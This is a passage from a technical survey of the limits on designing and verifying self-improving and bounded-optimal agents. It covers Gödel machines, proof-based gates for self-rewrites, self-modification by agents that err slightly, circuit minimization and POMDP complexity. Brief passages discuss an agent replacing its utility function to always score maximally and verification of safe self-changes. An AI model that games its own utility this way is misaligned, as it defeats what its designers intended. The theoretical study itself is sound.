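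Schmidhuber shows that this search takes at most a constant factor longer than the fastest proof-writing program would. But that factor is about 1/P, and for a 100-bit program P may be 2^-100, making the factor about 10^30. A Gödel machine could in principle rewrite its searcher to reduce this factor, but it would first have to find a proof with its current searcher.

### What "globally optimal" means

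Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal", in the sense that switching now is better than waiting for the proof searcher to find something else. The theorem does not show that the machine would find a bounded-optimal program. Waiting includes continuing the search, so a proof that switching is better already takes into account any rewrite the machine would otherwise find later.

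Suppose the current program will earn 10 units of utility, a proposed replacement will earn 12, and a third program, which would also fit on the machine, would earn 100. If the searcher wouldn't find a proof about the third program within the machine's lifetime, keeping the current program and waiting would earn only 10. Switching to the proposed replacement is then globally optimal in Schmidhuber's sense, although that program is far from the best one for the machine.

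The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent. For the rewrite to help in practice, they must also be true, because consistent axioms may still describe the environment wrongly.

### Improvements that a proof-based gate misses

Moser and colleagues show that any gate that requires proofs in a fixed sound system misses infinitely many improvements under their score without a time limit. A program can list every pair of programs that such a gate could accept by generating all possible proofs. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, adding them to the program's output would produce a complete list, but no program can list every improvement under this score.

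Now let q be a program that immediately outputs 1. It improves on p exactly when p never outputs 1. One could find out whether p ever does by running p while watching the complete list, until either p outputs 1 or the pair (p, q) appears. One of these must happen, so the method would always give an answer. Rice's theorem rules out any such method, so the gate must miss infinitely many improvements. Running q shows that it outputs 1, so the difficulty lies in proving that the old program p never does, which no amount of running p can show.

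This argument doesn't apply to a machine with a known, finite lifetime and a finite environment, because a proof can work through every possible history. Such a machine still misses improvements whose proofs take too long to find. Schmidhuber argues that these limits shouldn't worry anyone, since people can't do much either if a rewrite has no proof. But people often adopt changes they have tested but not proved, and some self-rewriting agents do the same.

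Another difficulty is that if the new program will act on its own proofs, the old program may have to prove that whatever the new one proves is true before approving it. By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic can't prove this in general even about itself. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. In a 2014 working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares found that in one logical model, simple approaches either prevent an agent from justifying obviously safe rewrites or allow it to put off an important task forever. The need to trust later proofs could affect even Schmidhuber's example of a faster proof searcher, since finding proofs sooner is useful only if acting on them is useful.

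An incomplete gate, which cannot prove every safe change safe, can still accept many good changes. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) compares gates that prove changes safe with classifiers that sort them by measured features. Suppose the measurements for safe and unsafe changes form two bell curves one standard deviation apart, and the classifier may accept only one in a million unsafe changes. It can then accept at most about 0.0087% of safe changes. A gate that can prove half of the safe changes safe accepts 50% of them and no unsafe ones. The advantage depends on how many changes have a usable proof. In a test on GPT-2, a small language model, about 35% did, and those proofs relied on estimated constants.

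### Self-modification by agents that make small errors

An agent may also change its own program without a separate test for accepting the change, by choosing the change as one of its actions. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that chooses, at every time step, both an action and the program that will choose the next one. The paper proves that self-modification is harmless if the agent always maximizes expected utility, foresees the effects of its modifications and judges the future by its current utility function. For example, a chess agent might discover a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always gives the maximum value. If it judges this change by its current function, it will reject the change because it would then win fewer games.

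Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, showed that the result doesn't hold for agents that choose slightly wrong actions. In their model, an agent earns between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts later steps by a factor γ, so the most it can expect from any point onwards is 1/(1 − γ). At the start, its expected total is at most ε below the best possible. If it can modify itself, its expected loss from step t onwards can be as large as

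min(ε/γ^(t − 1), 1/(1 − γ))

The bound grows exponentially because, at the start, the agent weights a loss at step t by only γ^(t − 1).

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the maximum total discounted reward is 10. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for every step in which it presses a button. It presses the button for 44 steps, then switches to a program that never presses it again. Measured from the start, the switch reduces its total discounted reward by about 0.097, which is within the permitted error. But from step 45 onwards, the agent loses all the reward it could have received.

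A program that never modifies itself could do the same by counting to 44, so the contrast with unmodified agents depends on assuming that their errors stay below ε in every situation, not only at the start. Tětek and colleagues also note that the decline doesn't matter to someone who really values later steps so little. It matters if the designer introduced discounting only to make planning easier. The same is true of a bounded-optimal program. V covers everything the program later turns into, but a late collapse hardly lowers V if the utility function discounts it.

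Inaccurate knowledge alone doesn't cause this decline. If an agent chooses perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) from any point onwards, with or without self-modification. For γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.01, the loss is at most 0.2 out of a possible 10. Tětek and colleagues found similar limits on the loss, which don't grow over time, for agents with slightly wrong beliefs about the environment or the wrong discount factor.

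## Hardness proofs for programs with a time or size limit

If programs have a time limit and the machine has finite memory, a designer could in principle answer every question from the undecidability proofs by running programs. These questions include whether a program halts, how fast it is, whether a shorter one does the same job, and which program is best. For some of these questions, mathematicians have proved that no method is fast in general, but for many others the proofs depend on unproved assumptions such as P ≠ NP.

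### What trying everything costs

Suppose the program memory holds m bits, the agent runs for T steps, and the designer can simulate each of N equally likely environments. Running every program in every environment takes at most 2^m × N × T steps, not counting the work of simulating the environments. The program with the highest average score is bounded-optimal, and the search certifies this because it tries every program.

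Testing every program that fits in 40 bits of memory, in one environment for 1,000 time steps, takes about 10^15 steps. A computer that performs a billion steps per second would need just under two weeks. With 50 bits it would need about 36 years, and with 100 bits about 4 × 10^16 years. Russell and Subramanian's chess machine has 67 million bits of program memory, and doubling the computer's speed allows only one more bit to be searched in the same time.

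The same method finds the shortest program for a given function, if the designer compares each shorter program with the original on every input. For inputs of n bits, this multiplies the work by up to 2^n. The record of these comparisons is a proof that the program is the shortest, so Chaitin's limit on such proofs does not apply here either. However, the record may be far too long to write down.

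### Predicting what a program does within T steps

Simulating a program for T steps shows whether it halts within T steps. A general checker can't do this much faster. Suppose a checker always gave its answer within T/2 steps. One could then write a program d that does the following:

1. Run the checker on d, with time limit T.
2. If the checker answers that d halts within T steps, loop forever. If it answers that d does not, stop immediately.

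If the checker outputs that d stops within T steps, d never stops, so the answer is wrong. If it outputs that d does not stop within T steps, d stops after about T/2 steps, plus a small fixed number for reconstructing its own text. This total is below T for large enough T, so the answer is wrong again. A correct checker must therefore take close to T steps on some programs.

The program q that defeats every gate works the same way, except that q has unlimited time, while d needs a checker that finishes well before the limit. d is also longer than the checker because it contains the checker. A very long checker could be fast and correct for all short programs, for example by storing a table of answers, but somebody would first have to work out those answers.

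The computational complexity of this problem depends on how one writes T. In binary, a limit of a million takes 20 digits, and each further digit doubles the limit, so simulation takes time exponential in the length of the input. With T in binary, the problem, called bounded halting, is complete for EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. This means that it belongs to EXP and every other problem in EXP reduces to it. If a program answers a yes-or-no question within 2^n steps on inputs of length n, we can change it to loop forever instead of answering "no", then ask whether the new program halts within a slightly larger limit. Writing that limit takes only about n digits, so the reduction is quick. The same argument works for other exponential limits, such as 2^(n^2).

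The time hierarchy theorem, which has a similar self-referential proof, implies that EXP contains problems outside P. This proves, without any unproved assumption, that bounded halting is outside P. But if one writes T as a row of T marks, the input is as long as the simulation and the problem is in P. For an agent that has to act within a thousand steps, simulating one run takes little computation. Designing the agent is hard because there are many possible programs, and sometimes also because each must work in many situations.

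### Finding a program and certifying it

Written out, the statement that a bounded-optimal program exists is

there is an l in L_M such that, for every k in L_M, V(k, M, E) ≤ V(l, M, E)

On a finite machine this is always true, so the designer has to ask a more specific question. If V(l, M, E) can be computed in polynomial time, the complexity classes are the same as in the lock example. Deciding whether some program has value at least v is in NP, and deciding whether a given l is optimal is in coNP.

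When programs are quick to evaluate, a designer with an oracle for NP questions could find a best program bit by bit and then certify it by asking whether any program has a higher value. The design problem is therefore easier than a general Σ2p question, although asking whether some program does at least as well as every rival has that form.

The difficulty rises to Σ2p when one program has to work in a huge number of situations, as with the lock's hidden variables. For example, a designer may ask whether a single program of at most s bits gives the right output on all 2^100 possible percepts. To certify that no program this short works, the designer has to show that every candidate fails on at least one percept.

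None of these problems would be hard if P = NP. A fast algorithm for NP problems would also solve coNP problems, by reversing its answers. It could therefore do the inner "for every x" check in a Σ2p problem quickly, which would turn the problem into an NP problem that it could also solve. The claim that some optimal programs have no short proof of optimality depends on the assumption that NP ≠ coNP. This assumption implies P ≠ NP, but nobody knows whether P ≠ NP implies NP ≠ coNP.

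### Making a given circuit smaller

Much of the work on these questions concerns Boolean circuits. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of AND, OR and NOT gates that turns n input bits into an output bit. It has no loops and uses each gate once, so limiting its size limits both the length of its description and the amount of computation it does.

Minimizing a circuit means finding the smallest one that computes the same function. Deciding whether a circuit of at most s gates can replace a given one is a problem in Σ2p, because the replacement must agree with the original on every input. Buchfuhrer and Umans proved in *The Complexity of Boolean Formula Minimization* (2008) that this problem is Σ2p-complete for formulas, which are circuits where each gate passes its output to only one other gate. Umans had proved this in 1998 for formulas with two layers of gates. The 2008 proof covers formulas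 with any fixed number of layers from three up, and formulas with no limit on layers.

These proofs don't cover circuits that reuse the output of a gate. But minimizing circuits in general is at least as hard as satisfiability, because a circuit that never outputs 1 shrinks to the constant 0. Restricting the gates can make minimization easier. For example, a formula made only of ANDs is shortest when it mentions each variable once. Hemaspaandra and Schnoor showed in *Minimization for Generalized Boolean Formulas* that for each set of allowed gate types, minimization is either solvable in polynomial time or coNP-hard.

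A designer who doesn't insist on the smallest circuit may have an easier task. *Oracles Are Subtle But Not Malicious* describes a randomized algorithm that finds a polynomial-size circuit for any function that has one, if it can consult an oracle for NP questions about the function.

### Starting from a full table of outputs

In the minimum circuit size problem (MCSP), the input is a table of all 2^n outputs of a Boolean function on n bits, together with a number s, and the task is to decide whether a circuit with at most s gates computes the function. Checking a proposed circuit against every entry takes time polynomial in the length of the table, so MCSP is in NP. Minimizing a given circuit is the same task, except that the input is a circuit, which can be much shorter than the table. The table has about a million entries for n = 20 and is too long to write down for n = 100.

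If one-way functions exist, as most cryptographers believe, MCSP is not in P. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs, and private-key encryption depends on such functions. *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (2016) also notes that a randomized algorithm with an oracle for MCSP could factor large numbers quickly.

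Whether MCSP is NP-hard has been an open question since the 1970s. Hirahara (2022) reports in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that Leonid Levin delayed publishing his founding work on NP-completeness because he hoped to include a proof that MCSP is NP-hard. The obstacle is that a reduction from satisfiability must turn every unsatisfiable formula into a table that no small circuit computes. There are far more tables than small circuits, so almost all tables have this property, but nobody knows how to construct one and prove that no small circuit computes it. Kabanets and Cai showed in 2000 that a deterministic reduction of the usual kind would also prove that some problems in EXP have no polynomial-size circuits, which is another major open question.

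A randomized reduction can choose a table at random. Hirahara used such reductions to prove NP-hardness for a version of the problem in which the table may have blanks, where the circuit can output anything. This version may be closer to agent design, since a designer rarely cares what the agent would do in situations that never arise. It is NP-hard even to approximate the smallest circuit size within a factor that grows as a small power of the logarithm of the table's length.

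For complete tables, Hirahara and Rahul Ilango proved in 2025 that approximating the smallest size within a constant factor is NP-hard under three strong assumptions. Their reduction takes slightly more than polynomial time. *Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions* (Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets, 2026) proves NP-hardness under two assumptions and with a polynomial-time reduction, but for a possibly harder problem, in which a circuit generates the table's entries in scrambled order. The first assumption is that indistinguishability obfuscation exists. This is a way of scrambling circuits so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two circuits that have the same size and compute the same function. The second is that no proof system for logical tautologies is nearly as good as every other. The paper shows that a reduction exists,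 but nobody knows how to write it out.

Another paper from 2026, *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size*, concerns circuits without NOT gates. It assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that satisfiability takes time at least 2^(αn) for some α > 0, even when each clause has three literals.

An unconditional proof that MCSP is NP-hard would matter less to a designer than to a theorist, because anyone who trusts modern encryption already has to accept that MCSP has no fast general method. With such a proof, the same conclusion would follow from P ≠ NP, which is a weaker assumption.

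### The shortest program that fits the data

A designer is more likely to have a list of examples than a complete table. Each example pairs a situation, written as n bits, with the right decision, 0 or 1. In 1991 Ker-I Ko asked how hard it is to determine whether some program of at most s bits gives the right decision on every example within t steps. He showed that no "relativizing" proof, a category that includes most proofs in complexity theory, could establish that this problem is NP-hard.

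Hirahara found a proof outside that category. It shows that even distinguishing two extreme cases is NP-hard under randomized reductions. In the first case, a fast program of s bits is right on every example. In the second, no program of up to s × n^ε bits does noticeably better than flipping a coin, even with unlimited running time, where ε shrinks very slowly as n grows.

In the first case, the right decision is always the parity of some subset of the n bits, meaning whether the number of 1s among them is odd. Without a limit on length, one can therefore find a program that fits the examples by solving a system of linear equations. But that program may be too long, and determining whether a short enough one exists is NP-hard.

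In simplified form, the proof starts from the problem of choosing as few items as possible to meet a list of conditions, such as "item 1, or both item 2 and item 3". Approximating the smallest number is NP-hard. Hirahara assigns each item a long random string and encrypts the right decisions. A program can decrypt a decision only if it contains the strings of items that meet the corresponding condition. Random strings can't be compressed, so a short program can contain only a few of them. The length of the shortest program that fits the examples therefore shows how few items can meet all the conditions.

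The reduction is randomized, so concluding that no fast method exists requires assuming that randomized algorithms can't solve every NP problem in polynomial time. This assumption is at least as strong as P ≠ NP, but most researchers believe both.

### Difficulty on typical inputs

An NP-hard problem may still have a fast method that works on almost every input a designer will meet. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, connected average-case difficulty with cryptography. They considered the length of the shortest program that prints a given n-bit string within t(n) steps, where t is any polynomial at least slightly larger than n. They proved that one-way functions exist exactly when this length is mildly hard to compute on average, meaning that for some polynomial p, every fast randomized algorithm fails on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of n-bit strings.

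One half of the proof uses an easily computed function that takes a program, runs it for t steps, and returns the program's length and output. Anyone who could invert this function on typical outputs could search each length for a program that prints a given string, and so find the shortest. So if the length of the shortest program is hard to compute, the function is hard to invert.

The theorem concerns exact lengths. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself, so "about n bits" is a good estimate for almost every n-bit string. But a designer's data are rarely uniformly random. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) cites later work that connects one-way functions to the difficulty of approximating the length of the shortest program when an efficient random process generates the strings.

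Knowing that a short program exists may also not be enough to find it, as Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) point out in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*. Finding the program bit by bit requires asking whether a short program begins with certain bits, and an algorithm that only recognizes compressible strings doesn't answer that. If recognizing compressible strings were NP-complete, one could translate this question into another instance of the same problem, but Hirahara reported in 2022 that nobody had proved it NP-hard.

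Liu and Pass's result left open whether some NP-complete problem has a similar connection to one-way functions. Allender, Cheraghchi and colleagues (2021), in *One-way Functions and Partial MCSP*, made progress on this question using tables in which all but polynomially many entries are blank. Hirahara and Nanashima (2026), in *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, study how to approximate the length of the shortest program that fits most of the data. They describe the data source by a number ℓ, roughly how many bits of outside help a program needs to generate an example.

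They show that NP is hard on average exactly when approximating this length within a factor slightly below ℓ, such as ℓ^0.99, is hard on average. Approximating it within a large enough constant times ℓ is hard on average exactly when one-way functions exist. Nobody has ruled out the world that Russell Impagliazzo called Pessiland, where NP is hard on average but one-way functions don't exist. In that world, the first approximation would be hard on average and the second easy.

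### Rice's theorem for circuits

Borchert and Stephan looked for a version of Rice's theorem in which circuits replace programs and "hard" replaces "undecidable". The most direct version is false, because some nontrivial properties of the function a circuit computes are easy to check. For example, a single run shows whether the circuit outputs 0 when all its inputs are 0.

They therefore considered counting properties, which depend only on how many inputs make the circuit output 1. They proved that every nontrivial counting property is UP-hard, where UP is the class of NP problems whose "yes" answers have exactly one piece of evidence. Suppose a property holds for circuits that output 1 on exactly k inputs but not for those that output 1 on exactly k + 1. Take a formula with at most one satisfying assignment and build a circuit with one extra input bit. When the extra bit is 0, the circuit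 evaluates the formula. When it is 1, the circuit outputs 1 on exactly k inputs. The circuit therefore outputs 1 on k + 1 inputs if the formula is satisfiable and on k if it isn't, so checking the property would determine whether the formula is satisfiable. This rules out a fast check only if P ≠ UP, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* strengthens this hardness result.

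Computing an agent's exact average score can be a counting problem of this kind. If n coin flips determine the environment and the agent either wins or loses, a circuit that simulates the game outputs 1 for each winning sequence of flips. The average score is the number of winning sequences divided by 2^n. A designer can still estimate it by running the agent on randomly chosen games.

In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) proposed a variant of Rice's theorem for efficient algorithms. They conjectured that if an efficient algorithm can decide a property of a function by reading a circuit for it, then an efficient algorithm can also decide it by running the circuit on chosen inputs, knowing only the circuit's size. They could not settle the conjecture, but showed that if one-way functions exist, it fails for questions that need an answer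 only for certain circuits.

The counterexample relies on functions that release a secret when given a program for themselves as input. Anyone who has a circuit for such a function can get the secret by feeding the circuit to itself, using encryption to process it in small pieces. Without the code, someone who can only run the circuit can't efficiently learn even one particular bit of the secret. These circuits are contrived, but they show that reading code can reveal something that no feasible amount of testing would.

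The original conjecture, now called the Black-Box Hypothesis, would imply P ≠ NP. *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (2011) illustrates the difference between testing a circuit and reading it by asking whether a circuit with n input bits ever outputs 1. Testing alone may require trying all 2^n inputs, about a trillion for n = 40. If the circuit can be read, the question is circuit satisfiability, which would be in P if P = NP. In *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* (2017), Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues conjectured that the hypothesis is false only if circuit satisfiability is easy. They proved that certain kinds of counterexample would make satisfiability solvable by circuits of less than exponential size.

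Rice-like results also exist for automata networks, which are finite systems whose components repeatedly update their states. *Circuit metaconstruction in logspace for Rice-like complexity lower bounds* (2025) gives a more direct construction for proving that questions about these networks are hard. The difficulty of some questions about networks with nondeterministic updates is still unknown.

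## Hardness proofs for agents with limited memory

Limiting an agent's memory can make the search for a good program either easier or harder. If the best agent would have to remember a long history, the limit usually makes the search easier, because there are fewer programs to consider and each is short. If the agent can already see everything that matters to its decision, a good program is often easy to find without the limit, but adding the limit can make the search NP-hard.

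### Agents that must complete a task

In 2000 and 2001, Michael Wooldridge and Paul Dunne introduced the agent design problem, which is to decide, from a description of an environment and a task, whether some agent is certain to complete the task. The environment has finitely many states and actions, and a rule determines which states can follow each action. In a history-dependent environment, the rule can take into account everything that has happened so far, for example by forbidding the agent to use the same action twice. Each time the agent acts, only one state can follow in a deterministic environment, but several can in a non-deterministic one, and the agent must succeed whichever of them occurs. The task is to reach a goal state within a certain number of actions, or to avoid all bad states for that long.

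Wooldridge and Dunne assumed perfect recall, meaning the agent can base its action on the whole history. In *On the Computational Complexity of Designing Bounded Agents* (2003), Laurence, Dunne and Wooldridge objected that such an agent might need too much memory to build, and they cited Russell's notion of bounded optimality as having the same motivation. They considered reactive agents, whose action depends only on the current state. A reactive agent's program for six states and four actions fits in 12 bits. An agent with perfect recall may need a separate instruction for every history, and after 20 actions there can be 6^20 histories (about 4 × 10^15).

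In deterministic, history-dependent environments, the design problem is NP-complete both for reactive agents and for agents with perfect recall. To prove that it is NP-hard for reactive agents, Laurence and colleagues turn a logical formula with n variables into an environment. The states are x1 to xn, plus a goal state and a bad state, and the actions are "true" and "false". The agent starts in x1, and either action moves it to the next state until it reaches xn. After its action in xn, it moves to the goal state if the n actions, used as the values of the variables, make the formula true, and to the bad state otherwise. A reactive agent has one action for each state, so it is a truth assignment, and it succeeds exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula. Perfect recall doesn't help in this environment, because the agent visits each state only once and could have predicted everything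 it has seen.

Memory matters once the environment is non-deterministic. In the next construction, after each choice by the agent, the environment sets a variable of its own to true or false. The agent sees this value, but the state at its next choice is the same whatever the value was. A reactive agent therefore can't adapt to the environment's earlier moves. It has to fix all its variables in advance so that the formula is true however the environment sets the others, and deciding whether such an assignment exists is Σ2p-complete. An agent with perfect recall can adapt each choice to the earlier moves, so the same environment becomes the alternating game that makes the problem PSPACE-complete.

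The memory limit also makes some tasks impossible. Suppose the formula is true only if the agent's second variable equals the environment's first. An agent that remembers the environment's move can copy it and always succeed, but every reactive agent sometimes fails. The reactive design problem is easier partly because it excludes agents that remember earlier moves.

Laurence and colleagues proved that the complexity classes stay the same when an agent's memory is extended to the last k states and the actions between them, for any fixed k. The classes are also the same for "oblivious" agents, which see nothing and only count their actions, if the input limits how many actions they can take.

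In history-independent environments, where the next state depends only on the current state and action, the design problem is in P. A designer can work backwards, first marking the goal states and then repeatedly marking every state in which some action leads only to marked states, until no more states qualify. Some agent is certain to reach the goal exactly when this procedure marks the starting state. The resulting agent is reactive, so the memory limit does not rule out success in these environments.

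### Three states, two actions and the cost of checking an agent

The problem can still be hard with few states if the environment depends on the history. Stewart (2003), in *The complexity of achievement and maintenance problems in agent-based systems*, proved that design with perfect recall is PSPACE-complete even with three states and two actions. The problem is hard because the environment's rule can carry out a long computation on the history. Since no algorithm can tell in general whether a program runs in polynomial time, Stewart adds a clock that stops the rule after a fixed polynomial number of steps.

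With three states and two actions, there are 2^3 = 8 reactive agents, so a designer who accepts the memory limit only has to check each of the eight.

Verifying an agent can itself be hard. If the environment offers only one action, there is essentially only one possible agent, so the design problem becomes verifying that agent. Stewart showed that this is coNP-complete with three or more states. One failed run proves that the agent is unreliable, but proving that it is reliable may require considering exponentially many runs. In a deterministic environment, checking one run is enough.

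Passing this check also certifies that an agent is optimal, because no other agent can do better at the task. If a reactive agent sometimes fails, certifying that no reactive agent always succeeds is harder. The designer must show that every reactive agent fails on at least one run, and this problem is the complement of the Σ2p-complete design problem.

Stewart also considered tasks that last exponentially longer, such as keeping a web crawler away from confidential data. The problem with one action and two states, which was in P for short tasks, then becomes complete for exponential time, so it is provably outside P. If the task never ends, the general problem is undecidable.

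### Agents that see only part of the state

Most research on limited memory uses a model called the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). At each step the agent receives a signal, which may be the same for several states, and chooses an action. The state and the action determine the reward and the probability of each possible next state. Earlier signals help the agent work out which state it is in. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a memoryless policy uses only the latest signal.

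Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best policy with unlimited memory is PSPACE-hard over a finite number of steps. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that the same problem is uncomputable over an infinite number of steps. For memoryless policies that always respond to the same signal with the same action, deciding whether any policy reaches a given value is only NP-complete.

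Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describe a proof of NP-hardness that also starts from a logical formula, here a list of clauses such as "x1 or not x2 or x3". The agent goes through the clauses one variable at a time. It receives the variable's name as its signal and chooses "true" or "false" as its action. If the action satisfies the clause, the agent moves to the next clause. Otherwise it moves to the next variable in the same clause, and it fails if none is left. It earns a reward of 1 if it gets through every clause. A memoryless agent sees the same signal wherever a variable appears, so it must give that variable the same value every time. It therefore earns the reward exactly when its policy is an assignment that satisfies the formula.

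With memory, this task is trivial. Nothing in the environment is random, so an agent that counts its steps and remembers its actions always knows which clause it is in and can choose a value that satisfies it. It can even satisfy the contradictory clauses "x" and "not x" by answering "true" the first time and "false" the second. Finding the best policy for POMDPs in general is harder with unlimited memory, but for this family the memory limit causes all the difficulty.

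Finite-state controllers, which are agent programs with a fixed number of memory states, fall between these extremes. At each step, the signal and the memory state determine the action and the next memory state. Lusena, Li and colleagues (1999) point out in *My Brain is Full* that such an agent is equivalent to a memoryless agent in a larger POMDP whose states include the memory. The complexity results for memoryless policies therefore apply to it too, but the number of candidates grows quickly as memory states are added. With 10 signals and 4 actions, there are 4^10 memoryless policies, about a million. With two memory states, there are 8^20 controllers, about 10^18.

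These results assume that the program is a table with an entry for every memory state. A machine with b bits of memory has up to 2^b such states, and a short program may describe how it moves between them. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (2009) constructs POMDPs in which every finite-memory agent that reaches its goal with probability 1 needs exponentially many memory states. A table for such an agent would be far too long to write down, although its memory might fit in a modest number of bits. The NP upper bound doesn't cover a search over short programs.

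How much an agent needs to remember depends on what it sees. In *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) considered environments in which the agent sees either the exact state or nothing at each step. Over a finite number of steps, the design problem is in NP even with unlimited memory, because the best agent only has to remember the last state it saw and when it saw it. If the agent receives ambiguous signals instead of nothing when it doesn't see the exact state, the problem is PSPACE-hard. In the proof, the agent sees the exact state with probability 1/2 at each step, so it may never see it and have to rely on the ambiguous signals throughout.

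### Guaranteeing a policy that is nearly as good

Lusena and colleagues showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a memoryless policy that earns at least a tenth of the best possible reward. They change the rewards in the clause-by-clause task so that failing earns 1 and getting through every clause earns 20. If the formula is satisfiable, the best policy earns 20, so the algorithm must return a policy that earns at least 2. Since every policy earns either 1 or 20, the returned policy must earn 20, and the algorithm would therefore solve the satisfiability problem. For any smaller fraction, a larger reward for success gives the same result.

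The same task shows that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always find a memoryless policy of at least average value. If only one assignment in a million satisfies the formula, the average reward is slightly above 1, and only the policies that earn 20 reach that average. A policy picked at random earns the average reward in expectation but almost always earns less.

Letting the agent keep track of time doesn't remove the difficulty. In another construction, the agent sees nothing, and the environment secretly picks one of m clauses at random. The agent then sets the variables one by one and succeeds if it satisfies that clause. If the formula is unsatisfiable, every assignment leaves at least one clause unsatisfied, so the agent fails with probability at least 1/m. Lusena and colleagues make the agent repeat this m^2 times and reward it only if it succeeds every time. With 10 clauses,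 the agent can succeed with probability 1 if the formula is satisfiable, but with probability at most 0.9^100, or about 0.00003, if it isn't. For large enough m, any algorithm that approximates the best reward within a constant factor could therefore determine whether the formula is satisfiable.

For agents with unlimited memory, a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the best reward only if P = PSPACE. Limiting memory therefore lowers the complexity of finding both exact and approximate solutions, but the problem remains hard.

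These proofs concern guarantees that hold for every POMDP. Lusena and colleagues stress that existing algorithms are fast and accurate on many POMDPs. They also cite a result by Burago, de Rougemont and Slissenko that good approximations are possible when the reward is the probability of reaching a goal and only a fixed number of states share each signal.

### Agents that choose at random

An agent with little memory can sometimes do better by choosing at random. Suppose a robot can't tell two rooms apart, and the door is on the left in one and on the right in the other. A memoryless robot that always goes left never gets out of the second room, but one that flips a coin before each move eventually gets out of either. The designer then has to choose probabilities as well as actions, which makes the search harder.

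In *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2012) studied an agent that sees and remembers nothing. If the agent can choose at random, it uses the same probabilities at every step, and finding the best probabilities is NP-hard. Otherwise it repeats one action forever, and a designer can find the best action by trying each.

In the proof, the actions are the points of a network, and the agent is penalized when it chooses the same point twice in a row or moves between linked points. Apart from a constant, its expected penalty is the probability that two independent choices are the same or linked. The agent does best by choosing evenly among the largest possible set of points with no links between them. On the corners of a cube, for example, it can choose among four corners, no two of which share an edge. Its penalty is then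 1/4, compared with 1 if it always chose the same corner. Finding the lowest possible penalty therefore gives the size of the largest unlinked set, which is NP-hard to determine.

Vlassis and colleagues also proved that the problem is in PSPACE, but it may not be in NP. In another of their constructions, the best probabilities depend on the square roots of the costs, so comparing the lowest cost with a target requires deciding whether a sum of square roots is at most a given whole number. A computer can calculate such a sum to any number of digits, but nobody knows whether a reasonable number of digits is always enough to settle the comparison. This doesn't matter to a designer who can tolerate a tiny error. The NP-hardness proof is a more serious concern, although Vlassis and colleagues left open how hard it is to find approximately optimal probabilities.

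Later work classifies many of these problems using the existential theory of the reals. The corresponding class, ∃R, contains the problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Here the unknowns are the agent's probabilities. The class lies between NP and PSPACE, and nobody knows whether it equals NP. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) compares three questions about reaching a goal in a POMDP.

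| Question | Unlimited memory | Fixed amount of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Can an agent reach the goal with probability 1? | EXP-complete | NP-complete |
| Can agents get arbitrarily close to probability 1? | Undecidable | NP-complete |
| Can an agent reach the goal with at least a given probability below 1? | Undecidable | ∃R-complete |

The first two questions differ because there may be no best agent. In an example by Asadi and colleagues, an agent that sees nothing can wait or commit. Waiting eventually moves it from an unsafe state to a safe one, and committing succeeds only in the safe state. Suppose each wait has a 50% chance of moving the agent to safety, and a memoryless agent commits with probability p at each step. For p > 0, it succeeds with probability (1 − p)/(1 + p), which is about 0.98 for p = 0.01. A smaller positive p is better, but an agent with p = 0 never commits and so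 never succeeds. No best agent exists unless the machine limits how precisely it can store p.

Requiring an agent's memory to be finite can make a problem decidable, even with no limit on the memory's size. *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (2013) shows that one problem about long-run average reward is EXP-complete for agents with finite memory and undecidable for agents with infinite memory.

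Random choices also matter when the designer doesn't know which of several environments the agent will face and wants it to do as well as possible in the worst one. If one environment rewards only "left" and another only "right", an agent that always makes the same choice earns nothing in one of them, but an agent that flips a coin earns half the reward on average in both. For agents that know only the time and the latest signal, Bovy and colleagues show that the design problem is NP-complete with one environment and ∃R-complete with several. With unlimited memory, it is PSPACE-complete whether there is one environment or several.

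### When the size limit makes an easy problem hard

If the agent always sees the exact state, the model is a Markov decision process (MDP), and a designer can find the best policy in time polynomial in the number of states. The best policy needs no memory of past states, but it may need a different action for every state, and the list of these actions may be too long for the machine to store.

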